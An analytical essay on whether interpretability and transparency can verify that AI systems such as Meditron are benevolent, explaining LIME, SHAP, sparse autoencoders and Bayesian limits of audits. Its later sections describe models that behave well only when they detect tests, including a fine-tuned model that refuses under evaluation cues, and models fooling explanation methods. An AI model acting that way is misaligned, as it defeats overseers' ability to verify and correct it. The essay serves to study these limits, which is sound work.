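# Does understanding how an AI system works show that it is benevolent and respects human autonomy?

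## The argument from understanding to benevolence and autonomy

Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) usually require that people be able to understand the systems that advise them or make decisions about them. The reason given is that without some grasp of how a system works, nobody can tell whether it does good, avoids harm and leaves people in charge of their own decisions. A stronger claim is that anyone who understands how a system works can use that understanding to establish that it is benevolent and respects human autonomy. Much of the comfort that people take from "open" or "explainable" AI depends on the stronger claim.

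*Fully Open Meditron* (May 2026) provides a concrete case for this question. It presents a family of language models (programs that learn from large collections of text how to continue the text they receive) for supporting clinical decisions. Most developers who call a model open publish its parameters, the numbers it computes with, but not the training data or how they prepared it. The Meditron developers published the whole pipeline: a training corpus audited by clinicians, the framework for constructing the data and training the models, and the evaluation protocol. In pairwise clinical comparisons, every Meditron model did better than the general-purpose model it started from.

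One of those starting points was Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers had also published everything. In *Apertus*, the model's technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write that this openness allows an audit of every step of development. They also warn that the models, despite a variety of safety tests, may still make things up, produce toxic text and behave unsafely in other ways, and they ask that nobody deploy Apertus without extensive additional testing. So the people with the most complete access to the model did not treat access as a substitute for testing it. Public statements about the model are more confident. When CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that hosted the training, announced version 1.5 in July, it quoted one of the project's leaders on "trustworthy, transparent AI" and a newspaper editor who said of using the model in his newsroom that "we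 know what we're building on."

What exactly does he know?

### Why a public network can still be opaque

The larger of the two Apertus models has about 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. The program splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer combines these lists with its own parameters and passes new lists to the next layer. The program then converts the last layer's output into a score for every possible next token. Engineers call the intermediate numbers activations. Anyone can download the parameters, feed in a sentence and check any multiplication.

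Reading the parameters aloud at one per second would take about 2,200 years, but their arrangement is a bigger obstacle to understanding them than their number. A training program, not an engineer, set their values through a very large number of small adjustments, each of which made the model slightly better at predicting text from a collection of 15 trillion tokens. Nothing in that procedure favours an arrangement that a person could follow, such as one parameter for a penicillin allergy and another for the corresponding warning. What the model has learned about penicillin is probably spread across a great many parameters that also serve unrelated purposes.

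Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, draws on Jenna Burrell's work to separate three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the person examining it may lack technical training, or the mathematics itself, an optimisation over an enormous number of dimensions, may not match the way people attach meaning to things. In the third case, the system is opaque even to engineers. Publishing everything removes the secrecy, and a good course in machine learning does much to make up for a lack of training, but neither fixes the mismatch. Meditron has this problem, as would a secret commercial model of the same design.

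### Where the argument comes from

The most influential statement of the link between understanding and the other values comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors. Floridi chaired AI4People, a European project whose committee of twelve experts produced 20 recommendations for a "Good AI Society". As a foundation for them, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six existing sets of principles, and Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, set out the comparison more fully. The six were:

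- the Asilomar AI Principles
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- the engineers' association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics
- a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society organisations.

The six documents together yielded 47 principles. Floridi and Cowls found that most of these fitted under four headings that medical ethicists already used, following Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. All six documents also referred to a need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, under names such as "transparency" and "intelligibility". Floridi and Cowls made this a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility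 ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

They then explain how explicability supports each of the other four principles. For AI to do good and avoid harm, they write, "we must be able to understand the good or harm" that it is actually doing to society, and in which ways. For AI to promote human autonomy, people deciding whether to hand a decision to a machine must know how it would act in their place. For AI to be just, people must know whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, which requires an adequate understanding of why it went wrong.

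Floridi and Cowls report that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group largely adopted the framework in its guidelines for trustworthy AI, and that these guidelines influenced a recommendation by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that reached 42 countries. Floridi was a member of the expert group, so this adoption is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it may seem. Floridi and Cowls also acknowledge as a limitation that all six original documents came from either global initiatives or western liberal democracies.

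Jobin and colleagues (2019) reviewed 84 ethics guidelines and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. Non-maleficence appeared in 60, beneficence in 41, and freedom and autonomy, which transparency is supposed to protect, in only 34. Robbins, who opposes a principle of explicability, concedes that such agreement among ethicists, practitioners, journalists and policymakers is unusual.

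### A condition, not a guarantee

By using the word "must", Floridi and Cowls make understanding a necessary condition. They say that AI cannot be beneficent unless people can understand the good or harm it does. They do not say that understanding is sufficient, either to guarantee that a system is beneficent or to let people tell whether it is. Similarly, an auditor must be able to read a company's accounts to clear it of fraud, but the accounts may reveal fraud or leave the question open.

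Some philosophers doubt that understanding how a system works is even necessary. Cheon offers the example of a pill whose physiological mechanism nobody knows. If trials have proved it safe and effective, and doctors know when to prescribe it and when not to, nobody needs to explain how it works. *Justifiability and AI* (April 2026) goes further and argues that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as they can justify it. The paper distinguishes motivating reasons, which actually moved an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An explanation needs motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones.

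Cheon's pill example shows that we can have good evidence of something's effects without understanding how it works. The example is less helpful for morally loaded decisions about particular people, as Cheon also argues, because a person refused a loan or a job by an algorithm has a claim to a fair process as well as an accurate result. It is hard to establish whether the process was fair when nobody can find out the basis for the algorithm's result.

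A separate dispute is whether explicability should count as a fifth moral principle. Critics argue that a moral principle is a general norm of conduct, such as the norm against causing harm, and that explicability only provides knowledge people need to follow such norms. In their view, an opaque program that times traffic lights well and harms nobody is not made wrong by its opacity, and where opacity is wrong, one of the original four principles already explains why. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, defends the fifth principle for medicine. He argues that principles in the tradition of Beauchamp and Childress can occupy a middle level between general moral theory and clinical decisions, and that explicability belongs there because it makes the other four usable, since doctors cannot apply the rule against harm to a tool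 that nobody can assess.

Some positions are intermediate. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a template for arguing, step by step, that the use of a system is ethically acceptable. It places the four principles at the core and adds transparency as a supporting "+1". Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless something more important overrides it, as the accuracy of a diagnosis might sometimes do. In earlier work with Matteo Turilli, quoted in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, Floridi called transparency "a proethical condition for enabling or impairing other ethical practices or principles". On this view, disclosure can also hinder ethical conduct.

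The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to whether understanding a system is enough to show that it is benevolent and respects autonomy. On each view, people want explicability largely for the sake of something else, and being able to judge a system does not determine whether the judgement will be favourable.

### What the terms mean

Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means not doing harm. People judge both by effects, but the two are distinct. A medical adviser that helps nobody and hurts nobody satisfies non-maleficence but not beneficence. Floridi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether non-maleficence is meant to prevent harm by the people who develop AI or by the technology itself, and they include both the intent of humans and the unpredicted behaviour of machines.

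To be benevolent is to be disposed to act for the good of others, so benevolence depends on an agent's aims or motives. A devoted uncle who gives terrible medical advice is benevolent even if he does no good, whereas a vaccine does good without being benevolent. The distinction matters for AI because a system may do good in every observed case while aiming at something else that happened to coincide with people's good in those cases. Calling an AI system benevolent also tends to skip the question of whether it has aims at all, in the sense that a person has them.

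Autonomy is a person's capacity to decide for themselves, including whether to delegate a decision and when to take it back. For example, a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues counted under "transparency" also used the terms explainability, interpretability, understandability, communication and disclosure. Transparency here means the disclosure of facts about a system, whether or not anyone understands them. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Explicability, as Floridi and Cowls define it, combines intelligibility with accountability. Meditron is about as transparent as a language model can be, since its developers have disclosed the training data, code and parameters, but it may be no more interpretable than a closed model with the same architecture. Its explicability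 depends partly on who will answer for bad advice, which no one can learn by inspecting the model. The editor who said that he knew what he was building on was right in the sense that he knows where the model came from, which is useful, particularly for a newspaper.

Verifying a claim about a system means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, that a stated property holds across a stated range of situations. For example, "Meditron is safe" is too vague to verify, but people could check a claim about how rarely it recommends a dangerous dose to adults with kidney disease when answering a certain kind of question.

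### Two readings of "how it works"

Floridi and Cowls ask "how does it work?", which would naturally be answered by describing a mechanism. But they explain why the answer matters by referring to the good or harm that AI does to society, which is a different thing to know. On a narrow reading, understanding how a system works means understanding the model's internals (its parameters, its activations and the computations that connect them). On a broad reading, it means understanding what happens to people when they use the system or when others use it on them.

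A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. A hospital could assign some doctors to work with Meditron and others to work without it, compare their patients' outcomes, and learn a great deal about the good or harm it does without looking inside the network. A researcher might trace in detail how the model arrives at a recommended dose and still not know whether the hospital's patients are better off. That also depends on which patients come in, whether doctors follow the advice, and what they would have prescribed on their own.

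It is easy to slip from the narrow reading to the broad one. *Seen but overlooked*, a recent study of how AI ethics treats animals, restates Floridi and Cowls's principle as a demand that AI technologies be understandable "in a technical sense so that people know" what good or harm to expect from them. The argument depends on the words "so that", which imply that people who understand the technical facts will also know the social effects, and nobody has yet given a reason to think that this follows.

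On the broad reading, the argument is close to a tautology. If understanding a system includes knowing what good and harm it does, then anyone who understands it knows whether it is beneficial. This doesn't explain how people could get that knowledge, and it doesn't show whether the system is benevolent, which depends on its aims. Only the narrow reading offers something new. If the argument holds on that reading, people could look inside a system to settle questions they would otherwise have to answer by waiting to see what it does.

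### The six premises

The argument concludes that a person who understands how an AI system works can thereby verify that it is benevolent and respects human autonomy, and can use that knowledge. It needs six premises.

1. People can get an account of the system that is true and omits nothing that matters. Suppose Meditron advises a doctor to stop a drug and an explanation cites the patient's kidney function. The explanation could be false, because the model responded to something else in the notes. It could also be true as far as it goes and leave out the part of the computation that made the difference.

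2. The account supports conclusions about situations that nobody has tested. Doctors will bring the model combinations of illnesses that no evaluator thought of. Floridi and Cowls's own remark on autonomy depends on this premise, since a person who is deciding whether to delegate needs to know how the machine *would* act, which is a claim about cases that have not yet come up.

3. The account reveals what the system aims at. The conclusion about benevolence cannot do without this. A model that recommends cautious treatment might be pursuing the patient's recovery or the approval of whoever rates its answers, or it might have nothing that deserves the name of an aim. Someone could follow every step of the arithmetic and remain unsure which.

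4. People know which aims and effects are good. No description of a network contains the answer to whether a few more months of life are worth a painful treatment. A related worry is Robbins's, which Cheon reports: an applicant who learns why an algorithm refused a loan may still be unable to judge whether the reason was a good one.

5. Facts about the system settle whether it respects people's autonomy. Imagine two patients who receive identical advice from identical copies of Meditron. One asked for the advice and is free to ignore it. The other has an insurer that will pay only for what the model recommends. The internals are the same in both cases, so if the second patient's autonomy suffers, the difference must lie somewhere else.

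6. Someone who has the understanding can act on it, and will. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a medical model may have no say over the hospital that runs it, while the hospital may have the authority to switch it off and no idea that the flaw exists. Floridi and Cowls write of what "we" must be able to understand, but they also observe that a small fraction of humanity develops these technologies while almost everyone else lives with the results.

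## Whether an explanation is true and complete

People who say they understand an AI system may mean one of three things. The model may be simple enough to read, like a points system on a sheet of paper. They may have a post hoc explanation, which accounts for a complex model's output after the fact, often by fitting a simpler model to it. Or they may have a mechanistic account, which traces the output to the computation inside the network.

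Premise 1 requires an explanation that is true and omits nothing that matters. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that actually produced the output. Its coverage is the share of the model's behaviour or computation that the analysis examined. An explanation can be faithful but have low coverage, for example if it perfectly describes only a small part of a network.

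### Models that people can read

A readable model satisfies premise 1 easily, because the model is its own explanation. *Justifiability and AI* describes a hypothetical transparent rule for allocating donated organs that weighs all the proper factors but also cuts the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. The paper uses this example to show that understanding a system can reduce people's trust in it. The rule is also a complete explanation, because anyone who reads all of it has seen everything that can affect the result. She can find the clause about the car and confirm that there is no clause about ethnicity.

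According to the same paper, it can be hard to find a simple model that performs as well as a complex one, and sometimes none may exist. The problem is worst for large models that handle text and images.

Some engineers force a network to route its computation through concepts that people chose beforehand. A network that reads chest X-rays might have to score "fluid on the lung" and "enlarged heart" first, then base its diagnosis on those scores alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that these models tend to lose accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting the network pass along extra information that nobody has named, which makes part of the computation unreadable again.

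### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

Post hoc methods dominate practice, according to Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs. One of the best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. Suppose that a lender's model has refused a loan to an applicant called Steve. To explain the refusal, LIME does the following:

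1. It creates a large number of artificial applicants by altering Steve's details at random, for instance by giving one a higher income and another fewer debts.
2. It runs the lender's model on each artificial applicant and records the output.
3. It gives each artificial applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely that applicant resembles Steve.
4. It fits a linear model to these results. A linear model multiplies each detail by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the products. If f(z) is the lender's output for applicant z, g(z) is the linear model's output and w(z) is the weight, LIME looks for coefficients that make the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² small, while keeping the number of details in g low enough for a person to read.
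5. It reports the coefficients as the explanation.

Steve might then learn that his debts counted against him and that he would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income. If the linear model fits well around his case, this explanation is useful and roughly true. But the coefficients would differ for another applicant, and *Justifiability and AI* calls the explanation a rationalisation of the decision about one person.

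Local explanations of the same model can differ greatly from patient to patient. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk score of x², where x is how far the patient's blood potassium is above normal (positive) or below it (negative). This shape is sensible because too much potassium and too little are both dangerous. For a patient at x = 1, nearby artificial patients at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.81 and 1.21. The score rises by 0.40 over a distance of 0.2, so the fitted line has a slope of +2, and the explanation is that more potassium raises the risk. For a patient at x = −1, artificial patients at −1.1 and −0.9 score 1.21 and 0.81, so the slope is −2, and the explanation is that more potassium lowers the risk. For a patient at exactly x = 0, the slope is 0, and the explanation is that potassium makes no difference.

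Each of these correctly describes the same model near one point, but may not hold elsewhere. The line that touches the curve at x = 1 is 2x − 1. At x = 1.1 it predicts 1.2, close to the true score of 1.21, but at x = −1 it predicts −3 when the true score is 1. A doctor could guess the shape of the curve from a few explanations if the model had a single input, but if it had hundreds of inputs that affect one another, she could collect explanations for a long time and still not know what the model would do with the next patient.

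SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. *Justifiability and AI* illustrates the method with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10, and Bob adds $10 by joining. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Each passenger's share is the average of what they add in the two orders, so Alice pays (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob pays (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50. SHAP treats inputs such as income and debt as the passengers and the prediction as the fare. Ten inputs can join in 3,628,800 orders, so programs usually estimate the shares.

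The shares aren't enough to work out the tariff, even though they always add up to the fare and so look like a full account of it. If the taxi company had charged $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob, regardless of who booked first, the shares would have been the same. So two models that combine their inputs in different ways can have identical SHAP explanations for a given case.

In their general-purpose forms, LIME and SHAP work from a model's inputs and outputs, without examining anything inside it. Barez and colleagues report that different methods for crediting inputs can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that researchers have shown some of them to be insensitive to the model's parameters. An explanation that stays the same when the model changes can't be a faithful description of the model. Sengupta and colleagues add that a developer can manipulate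 SHAP so that it credits innocent inputs while the model actually decides on a sensitive one such as race. A model could do this by learning to recognise the artificial cases that the method feeds it and behaving well on those. (Why someone might prefer a reassuring explanation is a separate matter.)

### What researchers look for inside a network

People who study an artificial network have an advantage over people who study a brain. They can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. This lets them test whether something inside the network causes an output or merely accompanies it.

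Many of a network's neurons, which are individual numbers it computes, respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) defines as storing more concepts than the network has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many of these numbers. Each feature goes with a concept, such as penicillin, and strengthening or weakening the feature changes how the model deals with that concept.

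Probes are an easy way to find out whether activations contain a piece of information. A researcher could record Meditron's activations on a thousand patient notes that mention a penicillin allergy and a thousand that don't, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on new notes, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when giving advice. A powerful enough classifier might even succeed by exploiting noise, so careful researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. To find out whether the model uses the information, they can delete it from the activations and check whether the advice changes. If the advice stays the same, the model may still use the information, since it may hold another copy.

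A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for features without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes the activations at one place in the larger network, converts them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. If h is the original list of activations, z the long list and D(z) the rebuilt version, training tries to minimise

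‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, weighted by the multiplier λ, and it pushes most of the entries to zero. Researchers hope that each entry will then stand for one concept. People or language models read the texts on which an entry is most active and name the entry.

A circuit is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. One of the best understood circuits completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small two-layer network, one component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, another component uses this information to locate C and raise its score as the next token. Researchers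 confirmed the explanation by disabling components, which made the model worse at the task. Larger models handle the same task in more complicated ways.

### Three ways to be misled

Barez and colleagues name three mistakes that people make when they interpret such findings.

A method can rebuild a model's activations without recovering the computation that produced them. For example, two programs might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One keeps a running total, while the other calculates n(n + 1)/2. They agree for every positive n, so comparing only those totals can't tell them apart. But if n is −3, the first program has nothing to add and returns 0, while the second returns 3.

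Researchers face a version of this problem when they trace circuits in a replacement model, which substitutes easily read features for hard-to-read blocks of the original network. Barez and colleagues describe a test by Ameisen and colleagues (2025) on an 18-layer network. On its own, the replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. To make the two agree exactly on a particular prompt, the researchers copy some of the original's intermediate results and correct the replacement's errors at each layer, but those corrections represent computation that nobody has explained.

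Another mistake is to treat a circuit that suffices for the test cases as a complete explanation of the model's behaviour. Imagine that a medical model answers 90 of 100 dosing questions correctly. Researchers disable everything outside a certain circuit and the model still gets 81 right, so the circuit preserves 90 per cent of the performance. But when they disable only the circuit, the model still gets 60 right. Performance falls by only a third because other pathways can do much of the same work. The test questions may also have been too alike. If all of them gave kidney function as a laboratory value, the circuit may contribute nothing when a doctor writes "kidneys not great" in the notes.

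A third problem is that a feature's label can be sensible without accurately describing what the feature does. Suppose a feature in a sparse autoencoder is active on words beginning with S and is labeled accordingly. Barez and colleagues explain that this feature may be inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" is active instead. Anyone relying on the label would then conclude that "short" doesn't begin with S. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point can also produce a substantially different set of features, and often fewer than half stay the same. We would expect more agreement if the features were simply there in the network to be found.

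Barez and colleagues imagine a team that selects the 1,000 features whose descriptions seem most relevant to malice, finds that none of them contributes to deceptive behaviour, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless description could still have contributed, and the team would have excluded it at the start. To guard against this, researchers can test what a feature does by removing it to see whether the behaviour goes away, activating it alone to see whether the behaviour appears, and checking that unrelated behaviours stay the same.

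### An explanation that needed revising twice

A series of studies on very small networks shows that even careful causal testing may not be enough. The networks learned the operations of a mathematical group, which is a collection of operations where doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing a single one from the collection. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards are an example. The network receives two operations and has to name the single operation that matches their combined effect. It is hard to think of better conditions for explaining a network, because the task has an exact mathematical description and, with 120 operations, only 14,400 pairs to check.

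According to Barez and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) first explained the networks using representation theory, which replaces each operation with a grid of numbers so that multiplying the grids combines the operations. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are sets of related operations, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the top card to the bottom. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both explanations were incomplete and presented a broader framework that covers both.

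This can be read as a success because researchers corrected one another within two years. The earlier explanations also presumably captured something real, since the last framework incorporated them. But someone who relied on the first explanation in 2023 could not have known what it left out. If explanations of a network that does one well-defined piece of mathematics needed revising, a user of Meditron should expect the same of explanations of its medical advice.

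The underlying difficulty is that the evidence may not meet the condition of identifiability, which requires it to fit only one of the rival hypotheses. Barez and colleagues accept that several explanations may remain consistent with every observation and experiment, even after a great deal of work. A good fit can also be weak evidence. They cite a finding that researchers can make an explanation fit a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, if they allow a complicated enough translation between the network's activations and the steps of the explanation.

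### What a search of 30 per cent can show

Coverage matters most when someone claims that a model does not contain something. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a team searches a model for a deception circuit, meaning a set of components that work together to mislead people, and reports that there is none. The search covered 30 per cent of the model's computation, so the other 70 per cent might contain one.

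The result is some evidence against a deception circuit, but much weaker evidence than "no deception circuit" implies. Suppose that before the search, the team put the chance of such a circuit at 10 per cent, that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the search never misses a circuit in the part it covers. The chance that there is a circuit in the 70 per cent not searched is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. The chance that there is no circuit, in which case the search is bound to find nothing, is 0.90. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a deception circuit is therefore 0.07/(0.07 + 0.90), or about 7 per cent.

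Suppose a team initially puts the probability that a model has deception circuits at 10 per cent, then examines part of the model and finds none. How far the probability should fall depends on where the team looked. If the team had good reason to think that the examined part would contain 80 per cent of such circuits, the probability would fall to about 2 per cent. But Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to carry out computations in ways that resist analysis. If the examined part would contain only 5 per cent of deception circuits, the probability would fall only to about 9.5 per cent.

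A real team would not have even the 30 per cent figure. Barez and colleagues ask the reader to assume that someone can measure the share, but elsewhere they explain that this is hard because estimating how much an explanation leaves out would require understanding the missing part. Counting components doesn't solve the problem, because a tenth of the connections in a network may account for most of its output on one question and almost none on another.

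If the team had found a deception circuit and confirmed by experiment that it misleads people, the unexamined 70 per cent would not have mattered much, because one example is enough to show that a fault exists. Ruling out a fault requires looking everywhere it could be, so partial understanding is much better for finding faults than for ruling them out. This is a problem for the argument from understanding to benevolence, because respecting people's autonomy partly means not manipulating them.

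### Stating what the analysis covered

Defenders of mechanistic research can fairly reply that no science has complete accounts. A cardiologist can replace a valve without knowing everything about the heart. Sengupta and colleagues argue that mechanistic evidence is well suited to audits and certification because others can repeat the experiments behind it. They suggest that if engineers built models from traceable circuits, a regulator could confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination laws.

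The reply is right that partial accounts are informative, and later work on auditing models gives some examples. But the regulator has a harder task than the cardiologist. To confirm compliance, she has to show that an applicant's ethnicity does not affect the decision, even indirectly through a postcode or a surname. Tracing one lawful circuit isn't enough for this, so she would need a model whose design ruled out other routes. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic methods do not yet scale to the most advanced models, and they warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model fails under scrutiny and gives auditors false confidence.

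Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, and with which tools. For example, a team may have searched only the tenth of a model's components and connections with the highest attribution scores, which are estimates of how much each contributes to the behaviour under study. It should then report that it found no deception circuit in that tenth, not that the model has none. Readers then know where the team looked and that a deception circuit could still exist elsewhere.

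A careful claim about a medical model would need more detail, as in this example: "We examined version 2 of the model on 2,000 notes about adults with kidney disease. Among the tenth of connections with the highest attribution scores, we found no pathway by which the patient's insurer affected the recommended dose. When we planted 20 such pathways in copies of the model, the same method found 17." A reader can see that this claim doesn't extend to children or to the other nine tenths of the connections, and that the method missed three of the 20 planted pathways. Barez and colleagues advise against treating even a well-worded mechanistic finding as sufficient evidence on its own. They recommend combining it with tests of the model's behaviour, including tests by people who are trying to make the model fail.

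## What it takes to verify a claim about untested situations

Premise 2 requires an account of a system to support conclusions about situations nobody has tested. A careful team reports what it examined, such as 2,000 notes about adults with kidney disease, but a hospital wants to know how the model will advise on future patients.

A claim about untested situations can be supported by evidence, verified or proved. Evidence makes a claim more probable, but there can be good evidence for a false claim. A hundred good answers from Meditron, for example, are evidence that it handles penicillin allergies well. Verifying a claim also requires stating the property, the range of situations and the degree of confidence. A large trial might verify that Meditron overlooks a penicillin allergy in fewer than one in a thousand notes from a certain hospital. A proof shows that the property holds in every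 case in the range, provided that the proof's assumptions are true.

The claim that Meditron is benevolent covers every situation the system may face, including those nobody has imagined. We wouldn't call a nurse benevolent if she were kind only when her supervisor was watching, and the same goes for a machine.

### What clean tests establish

Suppose a medical model makes no dangerous recommendation in 10,000 test cases. Its failure rate may still be above zero. Let p be the chance of a dangerous recommendation in any one case. If the cases are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results. This rate is very close to 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

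For 10,000 clean tests, 3/n is 0.0003. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run would have less than a 5 per cent chance, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than 0.03 per cent. A rate within that limit could still mean up to 300,000 dangerous recommendations over a billion uses. To lower the limit to one in a billion, they would need about three billion clean tests.

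Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for the effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similar questions apply to tests of a medical model. If the person grading its answers doesn't know that two drugs interact, they will miss errors involving that interaction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which discusses drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 10,000 cases concerned pregnant women with kidney disease, the upper limit for those women is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent.

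All of this assumes that real use resembles the tests. The limit of 0.03 per cent doesn't apply to a hospital whose doctors write much shorter notes, or to a drug released after the tests ended. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing their cases at random from real use, but that won't be enough if the model can detect tests and behaves differently during them.

### Tests that a model can recognise

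*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, treats this as a problem of identifiability. It defines an evaluation regime as a finite testing procedure, which determines the interactions testers can observe. An alignment hypothesis specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. One hypothesis is that the model always follows its safety rules, and another is that it follows them only when it detects signs of a test.

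Each hypothesis implies a probability for every possible set of test results. The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis contains all the hypotheses that imply the same probabilities. A hypothesis is verifiable under an evaluation regime if its set contains no rival hypothesis.

The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers observe the model's behaviour in only a finite part of the possible interactions.
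- The model's behaviour can depend on a cue that is correlated with being tested.
- At least two hypotheses agree everywhere in the tested part and disagree somewhere outside it.

Given these assumptions, no test of the model's behaviour under that regime can establish which of the two hypotheses is true. Each possible result is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so any rule for choosing between them based on the results does no better than guessing.

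The third assumption almost restates the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. The cue is more interesting because it explains why extra testing may not help. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects signs of a test, a larger test with the same signs only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

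The paper illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. Visible guardrails always surround a bridge on the grid in the tests, but they are there only half the time in real use. One agent avoids the lava regardless. A second takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In real use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent.

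To show that a real language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on roughly 1,500 examples. For the same request, the correct output was a label meaning "refuse" if an opening instruction indicated that the model was under evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" if the instruction indicated ordinary use. The trained model chose the correct label every time on requests it had not seen before. Anyone who tested it only with the evaluation instruction would have concluded that it always refuses.

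However, the model had learned to switch in response to particular wording and had no general ability to recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, then tried 1,440 evaluation cases and 1,440 ordinary ones. The model refused in 458 of the evaluation cases and 501 of the ordinary ones, complied only once, and produced neither label in the rest.

Santos-Grueiro argues that because ordinary training methods produced the switch so easily, we can't count on training to favour simpler models without one. The training examples were designed to reward switching, though, so the experiment shows that models with a switch are easy to make but gives little evidence about how often they arise by accident. Audits that measure evaluation awareness in ordinary models are better evidence of that.

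Testers can also try to remove the cue. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be in a test or in real use. Let Z be everything it can observe and R be which of the two settings it is in. The paper derives the limit

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action, and I(Z; R) is the amount of information that Z carries about R. If the observations carry no information about the setting, I is zero and the model must behave in the same way in both. But a slight leak is enough to allow a noticeable difference. A cue that let the model guess the setting correctly 55 per cent of the time would carry about 0.005 nats (a unit of information, of which 0.69 would settle the question completely). V could then be as large as √0.01, or 0.1, so the model could give bad advice ten percentage points more often in real use than in tests.

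The other remedy is to examine the system's internal activations. If two hypotheses imply the same outputs but different activations, testers could tell them apart by recording the activations. Santos-Grueiro recommends collecting such evidence but leaves open whether it can separate the hypotheses in practice. Researchers would have to show that an internal pattern goes with good behaviour everywhere, not only in the kind of test where they found it.

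### How much a clean audit should reassure us

Investigators can use Bayes's rule to calculate what internal evidence adds. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, meaning one that its behaviour in tests doesn't reveal. If a model with such an aim would also pass the behavioural tests, their estimate should stay at 10 per cent however many tests the model passes.

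An audit of the internals can change the figure as long as its result depends on whether the aim is there. Imagine an audit that detects 70 per cent of hidden aims and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of models that have none. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have a hidden aim, and the audit misses 30 of them. Of the other 900, it passes 855. So 885 models pass, of which 30 have a hidden aim, or about 3.4 per cent. In general, if h is the initial probability of a hidden aim, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, then

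P(hidden aim, given a clean audit) = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

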